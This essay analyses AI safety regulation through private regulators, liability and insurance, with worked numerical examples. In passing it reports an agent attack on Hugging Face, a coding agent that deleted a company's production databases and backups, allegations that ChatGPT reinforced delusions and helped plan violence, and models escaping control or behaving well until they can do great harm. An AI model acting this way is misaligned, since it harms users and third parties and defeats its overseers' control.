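The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different arrangement called regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would write the detailed rules, check that developers follow them, and compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could take away their licences.

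One private regulator might require classifiers, and another might require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data. The government would accept either approach if the finished models met its target. Judging developers by the risk their models pose could lower the alignment tax without lowering the standard.

Developers might choose whichever regulator has the weakest requirements. Bullock raises this objection to the evaluators in Anthropic's draft, who would need no licence. He expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

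A licence helps only if a regulator stands to lose more from being lax than it can gain. Suppose lax checks would attract customers worth an extra $5 million a year in profit, and the licence is worth $50 million. Laxity pays unless the yearly chance of losing the licence because of it is at least:

$5 million ÷ $50 million = 10%

If the government acts only after a disaster, and disasters happen in 2 percent of years, the expected loss is just $1 million:

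0.02 × $50 million = $1 million

The regulator would make more money by being lax. But if the government retested some of the approved models and caught a lax regulator one year in five, the regulator's expected loss from being lax would be $10 million, and strict checks would be more profitable.

Private regulators are most likely to become lax when developers choose and pay them, failures are rare, and the government can't judge their work. The threat to revoke a regulator's licence is also weak if there are only two or three regulators and the industry can't operate without them. A government could assign regulators to developers, or stop a developer from switching after a bad assessment, but either measure would reduce the competition that was supposed to make regulation cheaper. The government would still need enough experts to retest models, though fewer than if it did all the work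 itself.

### Would the leading companies write rules that suit them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been warning about powerful Chinese open-weight models just as those models undercut them on price. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, says the timing of calls to slow frontier development is "very suspicious", though she also thinks the companies' safety concerns are real. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, fears governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel", according to the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

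Even a well-meant rule can protect large companies if compliance has a fixed cost. Suppose the paperwork and outside testing cost $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $65 billion, but 4 percent for one that brings in $500 million. The revenue thresholds in California and New York spare smaller developers most of this burden. But a company's duties jump when its revenue passes $500 million, which a gradual scale would avoid.

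A company can also support a rule that benefits both the public and its own sales. In the example with five companies, A gains market share because the law makes B, C and D match safeguards that A already has, but this doesn't make the law bad. It would be more suspicious if A asked for a rule that hurt competitors without reducing risk, such as a ban on all foreign models regardless of their safeguards.

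Incumbents may also prefer weak rules to strict ones. Critics of Anthropic's draft mainly complained that it would do too little to restrain frontier developers, including Anthropic. Lawmakers should therefore look for missing enforcement powers as well as barriers to new competitors. Von Thun prefers the European approach, which sets the same kinds of duties for all developers of systemic-risk models. Independent experts led the drafting of its Code and took comments from companies and civil society, so companies had influence but not the final say.

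### Foreign and open-weight models

A country's law can cover foreign developers that sell there. The Commission sent its requests to Chinese companies, among others. Arab48 notes that an open licence doesn't exempt a systemic-risk model from the European safety duties. New York's law applies to frontier developers that make their models available in the state.

The American thresholds could still miss important models. A company that gives its model away may have less than $500 million in revenue, so in California it would only have to publish a basic report, even if its model was close to the frontier. A developer that trains efficiently could also stay below 10^26 operations. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

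Enforcement is even harder once people have downloaded a model. A regulator can order a company to stop offering the model for download, but it can't recall the copies people already have or stop their owners from removing the safeguards. A government could instead regulate the cloud companies that host these models and the businesses that use them. This would cover much of the commercial use, including use by the American companies that have switched to Chinese models, but not a criminal's use of a private copy.

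How much these gaps matter depends on the danger. In the earlier example of biological weapons, an attacker needed only one unprotected model, so a law that covered four of five companies would leave the risk at 10 percent a year. In the other example, each of five companies had a 2 percent chance of losing control of its own model, for a total of 9.6 percent. If a law cut that chance to 0.5 percent at four of the companies, the total would be:

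1 − (0.995^4 × 0.98) = 3.9%

A law that covers only the leading developers could therefore greatly reduce the risk of losing control of their models, if it also covers the models they use internally. It would do much less to prevent misuse once an equally dangerous open-weight model is available. At the current gap between leading and open-weight models, it can probably delay that misuse by only a few months.

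## Insurance and liability as a way to price safety

Instead of telling developers which safeguards to use, a government can make them pay for the harm their models cause and leave the choice to them. Insurers then do much of the checking. In theory, this takes four steps:

1. Courts make a developer pay when its model harms someone, including people who never bought it.
2. The developer buys insurance against those claims.
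3. The insurer inspects the developer's safeguards, because it now stands to lose money if they fail.
4. The insurer charges safer developers less, or refuses to cover the others.

If every step works, harm to others becomes an ordinary business cost. A rival that skips a safeguard avoids the alignment tax but pays a higher insurance premium, so it gains little or nothing.

### What a safeguard is worth to the company that pays for it

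Take a developer with $10 billion in revenue and a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. Safeguards would cut that chance to 0.1 percent. If the developer had to pay for the whole loss, they would save it on average:

(0.5% − 0.1%) × $50 billion = $200 million a year

An insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge $250 million a year without the safeguards and $50 million with them, plus its own costs and profit. The $200 million saving is enough to pay for an alignment tax of 2 percent of revenue.

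Now suppose the developer's assets and insurance together come to $5 billion. It can't pay more than that, so the saving it counts is:

0.4% × $5 billion = $20 million a year

That is 0.2 percent of revenue. The victims would bear the other $45 billion of the loss. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof".

Such a company won't buy enough cover unless it is forced to. Suppose it has $5 billion in assets and no insurance. A policy for the whole $50 billion would cost at least $250 million a year, but it would save the company only $25 million a year in expected payments (0.5 percent of $5 billion), because without insurance, bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of the debt.

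Unclear liability weakens the incentive too. If courts made the developer pay for only one such loss in four, the $200 million saving would shrink to $50 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company has no need to insure against claims that nobody can win.

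Badly priced insurance can increase harm. If the premium depends only on a company's size, a fully insured developer saves nothing by being careful. Insurers call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and discounts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

| Situation | Yearly saving the developer counts | Share of revenue |
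|---|---|---|
| It pays for the whole loss | $200 million | 2% |
| Courts make it pay for one loss in four | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Its assets and cover stop at $5 billion | $20 million | 0.2% |
| It has full cover at a price that ignores safety | $0 | 0% |

### How far the states are testing liability

Someone harmed by an AI model in the United States usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this lets developers off too easily. If a company does all the standard testing and someone still jailbreaks its model to run a large scam, the company probably won't be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Negligence law therefore encourages developers to match the industry's usual practice but gives them little reason to do better.

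Lawmakers have mostly avoided changing this. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 doesn't focus on liability for harm, unlike SB 1047, which the governor vetoed a year earlier. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although the EU's revised product liability rules do cover software.

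State attorneys general are now suing under older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people. They allege that the chatbot reinforces delusions and has helped users plan violence.

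The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers a community. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

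California's November suit over the attack on Hugging Face goes further, because it concerns a company that wasn't using OpenAI's product. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK reported that the state also argues that unsafe tests endanger outsiders more than they benefit society. If a court accepts that argument, developers could be held liable for the risks they impose on outsiders before those risks cause large losses.

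The amount at stake is very hard to predict. California wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack. If the court counted one violation per agent, the penalty would be:

700 × 2 × $2,500 = $3.5 million

The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million people misled, the penalty would be $5 billion. An insurer can't set a sensible premium when two readings of the same law lead to penalties that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

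A developer can reduce its exposure to the misleading-statement claims by promising less, a weakness they share with SB 53. The nuisance claims don't have this problem, but courts haven't settled how they apply to AI.

### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most businesses that use AI have some insurance cover for it by accident. Their policies predate the technology and neither include nor exclude it, so an insurer might have to pay if, for example, an AI tool's mistake injures someone. The industry calls this "silent" cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers carry, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

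Insurers are preparing to remove coverage for AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

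*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that by April state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Approval doesn't require an insurer to apply an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. In October, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if the insurers imposed AI exclusions.

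An insurance exclusion raises the cost of all AI, safe or unsafe, so a careful developer benefits only if insurers distinguish between safer and riskier products.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often name AI as something they cover. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. These policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder, so they might not pay when an AI agent does damage using access it legitimately had. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent used its legitimate access to delete the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds.

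A few specialists sell insurance designed for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, agrees with the customer on an error rate for a particular AI system and pays up to $50 million if the system does worse. Armilla covers up to $25 million for problems such as invented answers and breaches of regulations, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million.

AIUC, which former Anthropic employees helped found, also runs a certification scheme for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and data protection. Testers run each agent through thousands of scenarios based on real failures, and retest it every quarter. In February, the compliance firm Schellman became the first outside auditor (Schellman, 2026). It collects evidence and writes reports, while AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificates.

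ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company to get insurance backed by the certificate, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accountants with audits, announced its own certification in May. This is close to the theoretical mechanism, in which the insurer tests the product and covers it because it passed.

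AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this to the credit rating agencies that banks paid before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that, unlike a rating agency, they lose money if an agent they certified causes losses. That difference is real, but its size depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passes to other insurers. The standard also doesn't define an "AI agent", so a company can decide which of its products to submit.

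Outside scrutiny may increase. In October 2026, the American accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC to offer a certification for business risk from AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

Certification mostly rewards protecting buyers. A business wants to know that a customer service agent won't leak its data or make up a refund policy. A certificate for that agent gives little information about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

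### What frontier developers can buy

The limits on specialist policies are far below what a frontier developer might owe. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That would pay for 0.6 percent of the $50 billion loss in the earlier example. Anthropic paid its $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

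George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Trout estimates that the most commercial cover any company can buy, for any kind of liability, is about $20 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can reduce the parent's taxes and provide access to reinsurance. But it has little independence from its parent, so it is unlikely to demand safeguards the parent doesn't want.

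Large developers can pay large claims without insurance. Trout judged that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each survive a $20 billion claim, and that Anthropic probably could too after its November share sale. For these companies, the $5 billion limit in the example is too low, and liability alone could motivate them. The limit still matters for smaller developers, and for catastrophes that would cost more than even the largest company owns.

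Developers also use contracts to pass losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a firm paid $200,000 in that period and an agent's mistake cost it $30 million, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, and the firm would need its own insurance for the rest. Developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims. These limits don't bind third parties such as Hugging Face, who never signed the contract, so court-imposed liability could change a developer's costs most when the harm falls on them.

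Insurers might also influence executives directly. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could strengthen the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. If staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. That would give executives a strong reason to fix known problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

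### Weil's proposal: make near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to fix the main problem in the example, that nobody can collect $50 billion from a company that has $5 billion. He would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as courts do to blasting with dynamite. The developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

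His most distinctive idea is punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen, so the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

Suppose the developer in the example has 20 near misses for every catastrophe. It can pay $5 billion of a $50 billion loss, so the uncollectable part is $45 billion. Spread over the near misses, that is:

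$45 billion ÷ 20 = $2.25 billion each

With a 0.5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, the developer should expect 0.1 near misses a year (20 × 0.005). Safeguards that cut both risks by four-fifths would save it:

near misses: 0.08 × $2.25 billion = $180 million

catastrophes: 0.004 × $5 billion = $20 million

The total is $200 million a year, which is the full value of the safeguards. In principle, Weil's rule restores the whole incentive without requiring anyone to pay $50 billion.

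The rule works only if near misses are common. Weil explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With Trout's ceiling of $20 billion, that limit would be $20 trillion. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, it would be $200 billion. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce no near misses.

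Developers could also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a developer that eliminated the near misses this way would save $225 million a year, more than it would save with the real safeguards. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would have courts charge the most for near misses whose prevention also reduces the chance of the related catastrophe.

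The attack on Hugging Face would be a natural test. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", and the direct damage was small compared with what the same agents might have done to a hospital or a power company. But a court would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster was, and experts disagree widely about that. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, though it left some room where the compensation is small. If the compensation were $10 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $90 million, far less than $2.25 billion.

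Liability also has less effect on foreign rivals. If a developer has no assets in the country where its model does harm, victims may win in court and still collect nothing. An American developer would then bear a cost that its foreign competitor avoids, which would raise its relative alignment tax. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

### Compulsory cover on the nuclear model

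Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Utilities wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and capped their liability.

The American system now has two main layers, described in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US nuclear regulator. Each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor:

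95 reactors × $158 million = $15 billion

Some smaller amounts bring the total to more than $16 billion. If claims exceed that, Congress decides what to do. The largest test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal fees.

In the second layer, each operator pays for accidents at other companies' plants, which gives it a financial reason to care about their safety. If AI developers shared losses in this way, a company with strong safeguards would have more reason to press its rivals to match them. But the nuclear charge is the same for every large reactor, however well it is run, so the charge itself doesn't reward careful operators.

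Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory insurance based on the nuclear example. The most detailed version comes from Trout, who works for AIUC and so has an interest in the outcome, though AIUC did not fund his research. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he proposed that developers alone should be liable for AI catastrophes, without proof of negligence but up to a fixed limit. His 2025 paper adds the details of the insurance:

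- Only the few developers at the frontier would need it, and only for named catastrophic risks.
- Each would carry about $2 billion or more, with no exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure.
- Captives wouldn't count.
- The developers would form a mutual, an insurer that they own together. If they refused, the government would force insurance companies to create a pool.

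The government would probably have to make such cover mandatory. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of it for 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, but that much more than $500 million would probably be unavailable. At those rates, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with an average of $1.5 million for the same amount of cover at a nuclear site.

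A $2 billion policy would not do much through its price alone. In the example, the safeguards would reduce expected claims on it by only:

0.4% × $2 billion = $8 million a year

That is 0.08 percent of the developer's revenue, much too little to pay for an expensive safeguard. Most of the benefit would have to come from the conditions the insurer set before covering a model. Trout expects a specialised insurer with a handful of clients to study each one closely, since a single loss could cost it $2 billion.

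Weil rejects a cap on liability like the nuclear industry's because he thinks it makes sense for compensating victims but not for making developers prevent catastrophes. With a $16 billion cap, the safeguards in the example would be worth $64 million a year to the developer instead of $200 million. Trout answers that companies stop adding precautions beyond some level of damage even without a cap, so a high enough cap does little harm. That may be right for a company that would already go bankrupt at the cap, but a $16 billion liability would not bankrupt Alphabet.

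CSIS raises a different objection, that reactors are few, stand in known places and answer to one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This is a serious problem for a scheme that covers every AI failure, but less so for Trout's, because there are fewer frontier developers than reactors. Lawyers would still argue about what counts as an "AI incident", as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns. If a criminal uses an AI model for part of an attack, it may be hard to say whether the model caused the loss.

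### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers often don't price safety. In 2012, the US government hoped that insurers would identify the best security measures and give discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers sent out long questionnaires but rarely checked the answers in depth, so a company that encrypted its data badly could still truthfully say that it used encryption. Most insurers then set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security didn't lower their customers' premiums.

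Trout has a more favourable view of the same market. Cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of their premiums in 2017, despite two enormous attacks that year, so they had charged enough overall. Both accounts can be correct, because an insurer that gets the average right stays profitable even if it can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Only the ability to tell them apart matters to an AI developer with unusually good safeguards.

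Insurers can also require a safeguard without pricing it. Their concerns in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Insurers could similarly refuse to cover any AI developer that lacked a weapons classifier. Such requirements work best for safeguards that are easy to verify and that experts agree on, and frontier AI has few of those.

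Nuclear insurance is the most encouraging case. The single American pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those that do badly. A 1981 study calculated from the pool's premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data showed that the insurers were closer. However, reactor technology was fairly stable, while a new AI model can make last year's inspection useless.

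**Insurers have little data on AI losses.** Past losses are a poor guide to future ones. They range from about 800 Canadian dollars for false information from Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Companies have strong reasons to hide their failures, and insurers sometimes avoid collecting details because a victim's lawyers might obtain them. Insurers also can't properly assess models that few people are allowed to use, such as Claude Mythos. They tend to do worst with dangers they haven't imagined. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

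**Many losses at once.** Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million because of an AI error. On average it pays:

10,000 × 1% × $1 million = $100 million a year

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, total claims will almost always stay below $130 million a year, and the insurer can plan for them. But if all the businesses use the same model, one fault could cause losses at all of them. The insurer might then pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but the $10 billion year would bankrupt most insurers. An Aon executive has said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked losses.

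This is why CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal fund for the largest AI losses, as it did for terrorism in 2002. Such a fund would keep insurance available, but if it charged every developer the same, or nothing, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest models.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should regulate AI directly, starting with compulsory incident reports, audits and tests. CSIS is much more hopeful about insurance, but its first recommendation is also a national database of AI incidents. Insurers would need that kind of information before they could offer frontier developers a meaningful discount for safety. For now, a developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards against external harm shouldn't count on lower premiums to pay for them.
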